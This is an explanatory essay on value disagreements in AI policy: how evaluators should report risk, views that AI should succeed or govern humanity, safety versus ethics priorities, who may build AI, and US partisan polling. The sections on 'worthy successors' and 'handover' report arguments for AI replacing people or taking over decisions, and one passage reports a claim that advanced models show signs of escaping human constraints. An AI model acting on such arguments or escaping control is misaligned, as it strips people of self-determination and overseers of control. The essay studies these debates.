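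Betz's advice deals with much of this. The evaluators can report both counts and explain that their result holds only if real attackers are no more skilled or patient than the novices. They can't list every assumption, so someone still has to judge which ones go in the first paragraph. But a reader who disagrees with those choices can see them, which is much better than getting a single word like "safe".

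The larger difficulty is that the government wants to know the chance of a catastrophe, and the evaluators measured only the success rate of 300 novices. To estimate that chance, they would also need to know how many people will try, what equipment they will have and whether the police will catch them. An honest estimate might run from 0.01 to 5 per cent. A legislator whose threshold is 10 per cent can use that range, because all of it falls below her limit. But if her threshold is 1 per cent, she has to vote with almost no help from the estimate, because the risk could be on either side of her limit.

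Someone with a risk aversion of 2 and no concern for future people would release an AI system only if its chance of causing a catastrophe was below 14 per cent. Better tests wouldn't necessarily show her whether a system meets that limit. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe passes 90 per cent of its safety tests, and a system with a 20 per cent chance passes 80 per cent. A few such tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably tell these two apart, even though she would release the first and hold back the second.

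Evaluators can decline to say whether a model is safe enough, but the company has to decide, because it must either release the model or hold it back. If a law requires evaluators to give a yes or no, the legislature should set the threshold and say how to count doubtful cases before the evaluation starts. Evaluators can then report whether the model met the threshold without deciding how much danger the public should accept.

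## Do people disagree about what future they want with AI?

A few people think it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity. Many more, including some who build AI, expect humans to survive but to let a superintelligent machine run society, and some of them look forward to it. More ordinary disagreements, about whose safety should come first and who should control the technology, affect far more government decisions.

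### Worthy successors

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, thinks people should prepare for AI to succeed them and shouldn't resist it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to expect AI to succeed people: nobody runs the world as a whole, so humanity can't agree to prevent it; researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Sutton also counts people who have greatly enhanced their own minds as possible successors.

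All four steps are forecasts, so someone could accept them and still be horrified. Sutton's view that succession could be good is a separate judgement. He thinks we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and take pride in what they achieve. Daniel Faggella, who founded the research firm Emerj, would welcome only some AIs as successors. His "worthy successor" is an AI so capable and morally valuable that people should want it, rather than humans, to decide the future of life. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities and kinds of value.

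This view is hard to dismiss if human lives matter because people can love, understand and enjoy things, since none of these obviously requires a body made of cells. A machine that could do all of these things better than we can would matter at least as much as we do, and preferring humans merely for being human would look like prejudice. Parents already expect their children to replace them and hope the children will do better. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a weaker version by the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who suggests that creating a successor might fulfil humanity's purpose and writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon." But evolution has no purposes, so it can't have given humanity the purpose of creating a successor.

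But children don't have to kill their parents to succeed them. If AIs can have valuable lives, people have a reason to create some and treat them well, but that isn't a reason to let eight billion people die. Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious, so humanity might also give way to machines that only imitate joy and curiosity. And people can care more about their own kind without being bigots. Teslo appeals to parents who want their children to have a future, and hardly anyone thinks a mother is prejudiced because she would save her own child first.

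Two people could agree that a certain AI was conscious, wise and sure to flourish, and still disagree about whether it should replace humanity, so this conflict is as deep as the one over abortion. A person's view on replacement can also change how much risk they will accept. In the earlier model of a single gamble on AI, a person with logarithmic utility who gave future people a weight of 100 would accept a 3.6 per cent risk of extinction. If she thought the AI that killed everyone would go on to build a civilisation also worth 100, her limit would rise to 40 per cent. But if she doubted that machines can be conscious, and so saw only an even chance that this civilisation would have any value, her limit would be 6.7 per cent, which removes most of the difference.

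Few people seem to think it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place. Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco say this, but she doesn't think the position is common, and only four guests in the podcast study defended anything like it. Neither source is a survey, and a view with few supporters can still matter if some of them are powerful. Teslo notes that Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, has compared humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts up a computer, and that he would consider it a great success if superintelligence reached the stars.

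Succession has little bearing on the laws governments are considering. Faggella favours international coordination because companies racing one another are unlikely to build a worthy successor. He could support the same restrictions as someone who wants humans to stay in charge for ever, at least until he thought one was ready.

### Handing over the decisions

People in the industry more often discuss a future in which humans live on in comfort and AI governs them. Critics call support for this "handoverism". The possibility of such a future complicates any estimate of AI catastrophic risk, because "catastrophic risk" includes a permanent loss of human control. If people gave up control willingly and for good, some would call it a catastrophe and others a success. Two forecasters who expected the same events could therefore report very different risks.

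Scott Alexander, an essayist with many readers in Silicon Valley, has described several kinds of handover. As Teslo understands him, he prefers one in which people build a godlike AI, become convinced that it fully shares their values, and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026) reports that many people inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Supporters argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive less, and they expect the same argument to apply to curing diseases and preventing disasters.

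Executives at two of Anthropic's rivals had already publicly supported human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future." An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control in public, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

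Amodei himself replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026, Newsweek) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. Amodei wrote that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for "efficiency or security," and that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as calling it "a terrible idea" to hand governance to AI. He called his view of tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug "mixed." In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he adds that giving AI more freedom is clearly desirable in many of these cases and will save lives.

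Altman had used the same words earlier that month, calling a gradual handover a "terrible idea," so he and Amodei agreed on the central question. Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling products that automate just as much, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, took his side. Castro thinks the executives may disagree less in practice than their rhetoric suggests. They also have a commercial reason to defend human control, whatever they believe. Mills reports that some of them privately fear talk of a handover is feeding the public backlash against AI.

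Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. In February he had told the *New York Times* that people would really want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* mentioned a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what the AIs think makes sense to reward in humans. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public.

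The February remark fits Amodei's distinction if he meant tasks like driving. An AI that distributes a country's resources is much closer to governing it, but he offered such a system as one possibility and said the distribution could derive from human values. He has also said there will be many cases where people want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. That clear statement about values counts against reading him as a supporter of handover.

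### Is a handover desirable or just hard to avoid?

People would disagree about whether to let an AI govern even if they all agreed that it would govern better than any parliament and never abuse its power. Alexander would apparently let it govern. Amodei would refuse, because he thinks people shouldn't give up self-determination for more efficient decisions, whether from an autocrat or an AI. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, would refuse because he believes God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents." No record of good decisions by AI would answer that objection. This conflict is deep, but the executives who quarrelled in November were mostly on the same side of it.

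Many people who expect a handover don't want one. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described the same resignation in a Harvard lecture that he later published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). He said insiders agree that AI will take over the running of governments and companies because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

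This is a forecast, and other people dispute it. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball argues that anyone who predicted a rapid handover five or ten years ago would have expected far more unemployment by now than today's AI has caused. He admits he could be wrong if AI-run companies begin to beat human-run ones. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, as Mowshowitz summarises him, thinks people could keep control by monitoring AI systems and keeping trustworthy ones ahead of the rest. But Barak expects this to fail at the current pace of progress, and doesn't know a good way to limit that pace. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to a handover, except not building superintelligence, is worse or unstable. If somebody found a stable alternative, many people who reluctantly support a handover would presumably stop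 supporting it.

Estimates of how many people support a handover are rough. Williams cites Teslo's figure of 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community, and says the idea is extremely unpopular with the general public. Teslo's figure should be treated with some caution, because she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published her essay. Ball told Axios that the view is extraordinarily common in AI safety circles and that some people there think it good, but he works for one of Anthropic's competitors. Even if these estimates are too high, the people who advise governments about AI are probably much more open to a handover than the citizens those governments represent. An adviser who is open to it should say so, because she may use "keeping AI safe" to mean something her audience would reject.

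A handover might also happen without anyone choosing it. A health ministry could let an AI decide where to send each ambulance, then which drugs to buy, then how to divide the budget between hospitals. Each of these is a task in Amodei's sense, and each might save lives. Ten years later the minister could still overrule the AI, but would not know when to. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears a world where people no longer understand finance, politics or science. For some critics, the loss begins with much smaller uses of AI. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), Zhou says he had the same feeling when he read Alexander's proposal as when he saw that Claude had written every slide of a talk he had wanted to hear.

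Governments face a more immediate decision about how far companies may let AI build the next generation of AI. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code in September. Amodei thinks this process may need limits. Wang finds it hard to imagine people controlling AI that improves itself without restraint, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants governments to obtain reports on how much of this work companies have automated. People who disagree completely about a handover could support such reports, because even someone who would gladly obey a benevolent AI has reason to want humans to understand how companies built it.

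### Whose safety?

People who want humans to stay in charge still disagree about which humans AI policy should protect first. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the social scientist Alondra Nelson raised this in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They argued that a purely technical approach to AI safety was inadequate, and that researchers had to study AI together with the people and institutions that use it. An AI can do what its developer intends and still harm people the developer never thought about.

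The disagreement had become public that March, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the angry response from researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination and the mistreatment of workers. These researchers thought the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from harm that AI companies were already causing. Some AI safety researchers replied, in effect, that fixing biased software while ignoring a possible loss of control over AI was like rearranging the deckchairs on the Titanic.

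Bristow and colleagues identify a difference over facts and another over values between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, though they warn that the two camps are partly stereotypes. Safety researchers generally think that people will eventually be able to build AI they can't control, while ethics researchers consider this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. In their work, safety researchers also tend to express a utilitarian concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to give priority to people who are already badly off.

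Suppose a government can fund only one of two programmes. The first would stop faulty software from wrongly cutting off benefits to 20,000 poor families a year. The second would reduce the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that kills 100 million people by one in 10,000, saving an average of 10,000 lives a year. A utilitarian would choose the second. Somebody who thinks the state's first duty is to the people it already treats worst might choose the first without disputing any of the numbers. But if the second programme reduced the chance by only one in ten million, it would save an average of ten lives a year, and the utilitarian might well change her mind. So a factual disagreement about how much the programme reduces the risk may matter more than the difference in values.

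In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety, mostly from research organisations. They used software to group the titles and abstracts by topic, then classified the risks and remedies by hand. The ethics papers dealt mainly with injustice and harm that AI already causes, and the safety papers with risks from future capabilities. Researchers in both fields worried about a lack of transparency, results that others can't reproduce, and weak governance.

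An abstract shows what a researcher studies, but that may not be what she values most. Someone who works on biased hiring software might be terrified of extinction but think others are better qualified to prevent it. So the study is better evidence that the fields could work together than that they want the same things. Bristow and colleagues also find that the two camps support many of the same policies, because both distrust AI companies and want stronger regulation.

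This conflict is easier to compromise on than the others, since a government can divide its money between the two programmes, while replacing humanity leaves no room for compromise. But it affects decisions governments make every year, such as which research to fund and which harms a safety test has to cover. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against avoiding the subject to stay neutral, because they think this leaves disagreements about power and priorities unresolved. An institute that tests AI only for its ability to help make weapons has chosen whose safety to measure, even if all its published results are correct.

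### Who gets to build it

Preventing a catastrophe may require somebody to decide who can build powerful AI, and many people fear giving anyone that power. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raises a version of this objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He is replying to Alexander, who wants to keep open an option he calls "plan C". Under this plan, the companies that take safety seriously build a dangerously powerful AI well before anyone else, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

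Vitalik Buterin finds this approach wiser in tone than openly nationalist plans to dominate AI, but thinks the two amount to the same thing. In both, a small group decides that powerful AI is dangerous, that its own members are the good guys, and that they should therefore build it first. He compares AI with industrialisation, which left 19th-century countries without it at the mercy of those that had it. So people who expect AI to matter as much will not want a few people in one country to decide who becomes a second-class citizen.

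Some of this dispute is factual. A long lead might give careful companies time to make AI safe, or it might only make everyone else race harder. But someone who values self-government could object to plan C even if it worked and the companies were as good as Alexander hopes, because nobody elected the companies.

AI catastrophic risk, as defined here, excludes a bloodless, permanent dictatorship whose rulers have perfectly obedient AI, because humans would still be in control. Many people would consider such a dictatorship as bad as some of the outcomes that the term includes. Suppose a law allowing only two companies, under government supervision, to train the largest systems would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. People who agree on all four percentages could still disagree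 about the law, because those who consider the dictatorship less than half as bad as the catastrophe should support it, and those who consider the dictatorship more than half as bad should oppose it.

This conflict is deep, and neither side is a small minority. Altman, Wang and Amodei all hurry to declare their support for human agency, presumably because they believe the public cares about it. The conflict also matters directly for licensing, because licensing means deciding who may build AI, and it gives whoever issues the licences considerable power. Other measures concentrate power less. A government could require every developer to pass the same tests and publish the results, although somebody would still have to enforce the rule. Alexander's essay was an argument against "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", or SURA, a proposal that employees who think their AI company is reckless should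 resign at once and explain their fears to governments and the press. SURA gives nobody new power over AI, but it could deprive the more careful companies of the staff they need to stay ahead.

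## Has AI risk become a partisan issue?

Most American voters in both main parties worry about AI and want the government to regulate it more. They disagree by party about how strict the rules should be, whether to slow down if China might not, and above all whether President Trump is handling AI well.

Political scientists speak of partisan sorting when opinions on a subject come to line up with party membership. This can happen without any clash of values. Suppose a president proposes licences for the largest AI systems, an idea few voters have considered. A year later, most of the president's party supports licences and most of the other party opposes them, because voters followed politicians they trust. Their views on how bad an AI catastrophe would be have not changed. But they now use information to defend a side they have already taken, as Pielke says people do in abortion politics,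 so a researcher who publishes an alarming test result helps one party even if she doesn't mean to.

A conflict of values can also last for years without dividing the parties. Americans disagreed deeply about abortion in the early 1970s, when Democrats and Republicans were about equally split over it. So the presence or absence of a gap between the parties in an opinion poll doesn't prove whether people's values conflict. A better test would be to show voters the same bill with sponsors from different parties. If their support followed the sponsor's party, most of the division would be partisan sorting.

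### What divided state legislators

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied how state legislators dealt with AI between 2019 and 2022, when it was still new to politics. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered their survey.

Democratic and Republican legislators expressed similar levels of concern about AI. Asked to choose, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans said that its social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than something that would be easy to deal with. About two-thirds of all respondents thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait. The parties disagreed about how to regulate, since 67 per cent of Democrats but only 38 per cent of Republicans preferred formal government regulation to something looser. These figures are rough because only 2 per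 cent of the legislators replied, and about 43 of those who did were Democrats.

Jacobson and her colleagues also followed four sets of bills through the legislatures of Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, reading the testimony and checking the votes. They identified four things that can trigger a party split.

How a bill's supporters define the problem can affect whether the issue becomes partisan. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that helps courts decide which defendants to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, which opponents called speculative. The Republican sponsor then argued instead that nobody could see how the software weighed each fact about a defendant. The legislature dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept a requirement to make its workings public, and passed the bill unanimously. Unlike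 racial bias, which the parties already fought over, secret software was a new issue.

The choice of policy tool can also divide the parties. In 2019, Illinois passed a law requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess their video interviews. Both parties supported it. Two years later, an amendment required companies that relied on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report the race and ethnicity of the people they considered and hired. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, but a small group of Republicans voted against it, and some legislators called it an unacceptable burden on small businesses. Because the amendment both added a reporting duty and involved race, this case can't show which caused the split.

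Who testifies also matters. When Colorado debated insurers' use of AI in 2021, the witnesses who opposed the bill or wanted large changes to it included ten insurance associations, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a Colorado bill to restrict facial recognition, only two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans voted for it. The bail industry helped draft the Idaho bill because software that led courts to release more defendants without bail threatened its business. This gave Republicans who usually listen to companies a business reason to support regulation.

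Finally, whether AI risk becomes partisan depends heavily on which existing area of policy people attach it to. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which kept it from becoming another argument about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this tactic "subsystem shopping". Because AI affects almost every area of policy, its regulators can look for the one where the parties are least hostile to each other.

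Some of the agreement between the parties was shallow. Republicans may have accepted weak rules because the rules gave companies tacit permission to use AI, while Democrats may have accepted them in the hope of passing stronger ones later. Jacobson and colleagues call this a "pseudo-consensus" and think it was already breaking down as lobbyists became better organised and legislators proposed tougher measures.

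None of the four cases concerned a catastrophe. All of the bills became law, so the study provides little evidence about proposals that failed because of party conflict. Its findings suggest opposite predictions about whether the parties will cooperate on AI catastrophic risk. Like Idaho's secret software, losing control of AI is a new problem that isn't associated with either party, which should make cooperation easier. But the proposed remedies, such as compulsory licences, require a stronger federal government, and the parties have fought over federal power for generations.

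### Who expects to win and who expects to lose

Party conflict could also begin with beliefs about the economy. In a November 2023 YouGov survey, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who would gain and who would suffer from AI. The questions covered whether AI would help workers or replace them, and how it would affect wages, hiring, prices and product quality. *Public Opinion Quarterly* has since published their paper, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, as *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*.

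*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) uses a statistical method to group people by their pattern of answers, without first sorting them by age, income or party. It describes four groups. Complementers think AI will make workers better at their jobs, substituters think it will take those jobs, sceptics doubt that it will do much, and the uncertain don't know what it will do. People who see AI as a threat tend to favour policies that delay job losses. Optimists prefer to help workers adapt, for example by retraining them, according to *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026).

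The study found that these beliefs already divided voters along existing party lines. That split needn't begin with values, because whether AI will replace accountants is a question about causes. A single survey can't show whether the belief or the party allegiance came first, though. Someone may join a party because of what she expects AI to do to her job, or she may get that expectation from her party's politicians. According to Magistro, substituters are more likely to want automation taxes, which are associated with the left, and limits on immigration, which are associated with the right.

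Like the state bills, this survey was not about catastrophe. Either a complementer or a substituter could fear an engineered pandemic or think talk of extinction is silly.

### What the parties' voters want

More recent polls ask about extinction directly, and most Americans take the possibility seriously. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll from the same month, in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Both questions are easy to agree with, since a person can think an outcome is possible but very unlikely.

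Democrats and Republicans seem to hold similar views on AI risk. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, found that supporters of the two parties perceived almost equal risk from AI, and concluded that it was not a polarised issue. A year later, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presented a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in each party, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

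The table compares answers to more specific questions. The figures from Labow, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) and *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) come from nationally representative panels. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* and *Trump and AI* (2026) use online samples weighted to resemble the population or the electorate, which is less reliable.

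| Share who say that... | Democrats | Republicans | Poll (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI strictly | 62% | 57% | Rutgers, July–August, 5,154 adults |
| Safety is their top priority for AI, rather than innovation | 80% | 73% | *Trump and AI*, September, 1,007 likely voters |
| Government does too little to regulate AI | 86% | 68% | Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, October, 2,980 adults |
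| Government does too little to regulate data centres | 88% | 69% | Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, as above |
| They worry about losing their job or hours to AI | 50% | 32% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March, employed people among 1,330 citizens |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow, September, 2,140 adults |
| They approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | *Trump and AI*, as above |

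Polls that ask different questions find that most voters in both parties want more or stricter regulation of AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 74 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans wanted more. A June poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, also found majority support in both parties. According to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 76 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans would support a formal government review of the most advanced models before their wide release.

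The parties differ far more over Trump than over AI safety. Even so, 42 per cent of Republicans weren't sure whether they approved of his AI policy, which suggests that many haven't yet connected the issue to their party.

A Rutgers survey provides some of the best evidence that views on AI are sorting by party. In late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans had confidence that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of Republicans. It's hard to believe that the parties' moral values swapped in under two years. The obvious explanation is that Trump returned to the White House and backed the AI industry, though the survey didn't test this. A majority of each party still wanted strict regulation.

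### Slowing down, and China

Opinion on slowing AI down depends heavily on the question. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and 30 per cent of adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47 per cent wanted them only to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. Yet Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Some people apparently support a pause when a pollster describes a bill containing one, but choose a milder option when offered one.

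Mentioning China changes the answers again. In December, Balara (2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to a rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China. Politico asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, and the public was split. Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the lead. The polls were nine months apart, so opinion may have changed, but Politico also stated more plainly that slowing down could mean falling behind.

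One of the clearest differences between the parties is over how the United States should deal with other countries on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to think it highly important to compete with countries like China. In a Fox News (2026) poll from May, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

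The partisan difference might be about values or about facts. One Republican may oppose a slowdown because she cares more about American power than a Democrat does. Another may care about the same things as the Democrat but expect China to race ahead, in which case a slowdown would give up the American lead without preventing dangerous AI. Pollsters could distinguish these reasons by asking whether people would accept a slowdown if inspectors could confirm that China had joined it.

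The goals of China's leaders are therefore important evidence. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

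The essay suggests that the two governments share at least a wish to avoid losing control of AI. It is much weaker evidence that China would slow down. A government can fear an AI catastrophe and still think the safest course is to build the technology first, as some American companies do. An essay in a party journal is also not a policy commitment. But it gives Americans who assume that Chinese officials don't care about the danger some reason to reconsider.

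### Jobs, data centres and children

In American politics, "AI risk" often means something much smaller than a catastrophe. Voters who tell a pollster that the government does too little about AI may be thinking of their electricity bills. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll in which existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Seismic's Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that warnings about extinction have not produced a lasting public movement. Both points are compatible with Quinnipiac's 73 per cent, since people can worry about something when asked and seldom think of it otherwise.

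The smaller issues divide people in different ways. Employed Democrats are much more worried about jobs than Republicans are. Data centres face opposition from people in both parties who live near them. In the Annenberg survey, 49 per cent of Americans opposed new ones in their area and 21 per cent supported them. Some conservatives who otherwise dislike regulation support it to protect children. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, has centred her technology legislation on children's safety.

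Campaigners disagree about whether to combine these causes with catastrophic risk. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that extinction is not the message that gets hundreds of people to a protest, and that the AI safety community needs more powerful allies. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a broad coalition would drop extinction from its demands because other measures excite crowds. The study of state legislatures raises another concern: each cause has its own history with the parties, so a bill that combines tests for dangerous AI with a tax on automation will probably get caught up in the party conflict over taxes.

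### The politicians

Politicians are split within the parties as well as between them. In *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It* (2026), the political scientist Kyle Saunders sorts well-known figures into four camps.

| | Favour faster AI development | Critical of AI or of the companies that build it |
|---|---|---|
| **Republican side** | J. D. Vance, David Sacks, Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen | Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn, Steve Bannon, Tucker Carlson |
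| **Democratic side** | Gavin Newsom, Ritchie Torres, Reid Hoffman, Alex Bores | Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren, Lina Khan |

Politicians do not fit neatly into these camps. Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed one AI safety bill and signed another. Bores, a New York state legislator whom Saunders counts as pro-AI, co-sponsored a bill on safety and transparency for the largest developers. Saunders also warns that Democrats and Republicans who attack powerful technology companies sound more alike than they are. Khan, as a regulator under President Biden, tried to stop mergers, while Hawley wants to change the law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post.

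The most ambitious proposal comes from the left. In September 2026, Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. It has not become law. Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks it would give China an advantage. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that he had come "to talk about AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. These positions alone would make AI catastrophic risk look like a standard dispute between the parties.

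The fight over state AI laws has been less partisan. Many technology companies want Congress to override these laws so that they don't face fifty sets of rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, with Blackburn leading the effort. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative think tank, polled voters on overriding state laws in June, September and November of that year and found overwhelming opposition in both parties each time. Conservatives can oppose it to defend the states' right to govern themselves, and progressives can oppose it to defend the particular laws. The White House has also softened its position on safety somewhat. According to RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*, Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 modestly increased oversight of the most advanced models.

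Money may matter as much as party. Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups funded by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer. The Verge reported that the network and a smaller rival, Public First Action, spent money in races involving candidates known for their position on AI, including Bores's. An industry that can win support in both parties has little reason to let either become the party of regulation. But politicians the industry attacks can tell voters that billionaires are trying to buy the election, which is a more familiar theme for Democrats than for Republicans.

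Voters haven't yet settled on which party would handle AI better. In April, 51 per cent told Fox News (2026) that the Democrats would and 46 per cent said the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. In September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for the Democrats. But when the Associated Press and NORC let people choose neither party that month, 39 per cent said they trusted neither, 23 per cent preferred the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans.

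The Democrats' win in November's midterm elections doesn't show what voters think about AI catastrophe. The votes most directly about AI were local ones on data centres, and they concerned electricity, water and pollution. CNBC counted 41 of these ballot measures in ten states, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them.

### The example of climate change

Climate change shows how partisan an issue can become. Most Democratic and Republican politicians in the United States now disagree about it so reliably that their views look like deep convictions. American University's *Dana Fisher, Up and Down With… Polarisation?* contrasts two explanations for this. The "intrinsic" explanation is that beliefs about the climate are a core part of people's political identity, and the two sides have grown steadily more extreme. The "instrumental" explanation is that politicians stir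 up the disagreement when it is useful to them.

Fisher and her co-authors measured the division in Congress and in the news media of North Carolina, Ohio, Nevada and Florida from 2013 to 2017. The division rose and fell, often as different people joined or left the debate, and domestic political events such as elections and policy battles affected it more than natural disasters or international talks did. This supports the instrumental explanation, because people's basic values don't change with each election. But the parties had already split by 2013, so the study is better at explaining why the conflict intensifies than how it began.

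The earlier history also suggests that leaders mattered more than values. In 1990 a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, signed a law that cut acid rain by giving power companies a limited number of pollution permits that they could trade. In 2008 the Republican candidate for president, John McCain, proposed a similar system for greenhouse gases. A year later, after Barack Obama won, only eight Republicans in the House of Representatives voted for a Democratic bill to create one. Republican voters' values can hardly have changed in a year, and their party's leaders had supported this kind of policy before.

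The remedy still mattered, because carbon permits would have raised energy prices across the whole economy, as acid rain permits never did. People who distrust federal power had a sincere reason to object, and some then found it easier to doubt the science than to argue about the price. This is roughly what Kahan's research on cultural outlooks would predict, and it is how a disagreement about government can turn into one about whether the planet is warming.

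AI could go the same way, but the parties' voters start much closer together, and neither party's politicians are united. Saunders describes a long argument among political scientists, some of whom hold that party leaders take positions and voters follow. Saunders thinks it matters at least as much that voters move to the party that matches what they already believe, once the leaders make the choice clear. If the first account is right, a president could make opposition to AI regulation a test of party loyalty within a few years. If Saunders is right, the Republicans who want strict regulation won't simply abandon it, and some may look for other candidates. The Rutgers survey offers some support for both accounts, since voters' confidence in AI shifted with the change of president but their support for strict regulation did not.

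## Which AI policy questions rest on shared values, and which do not?

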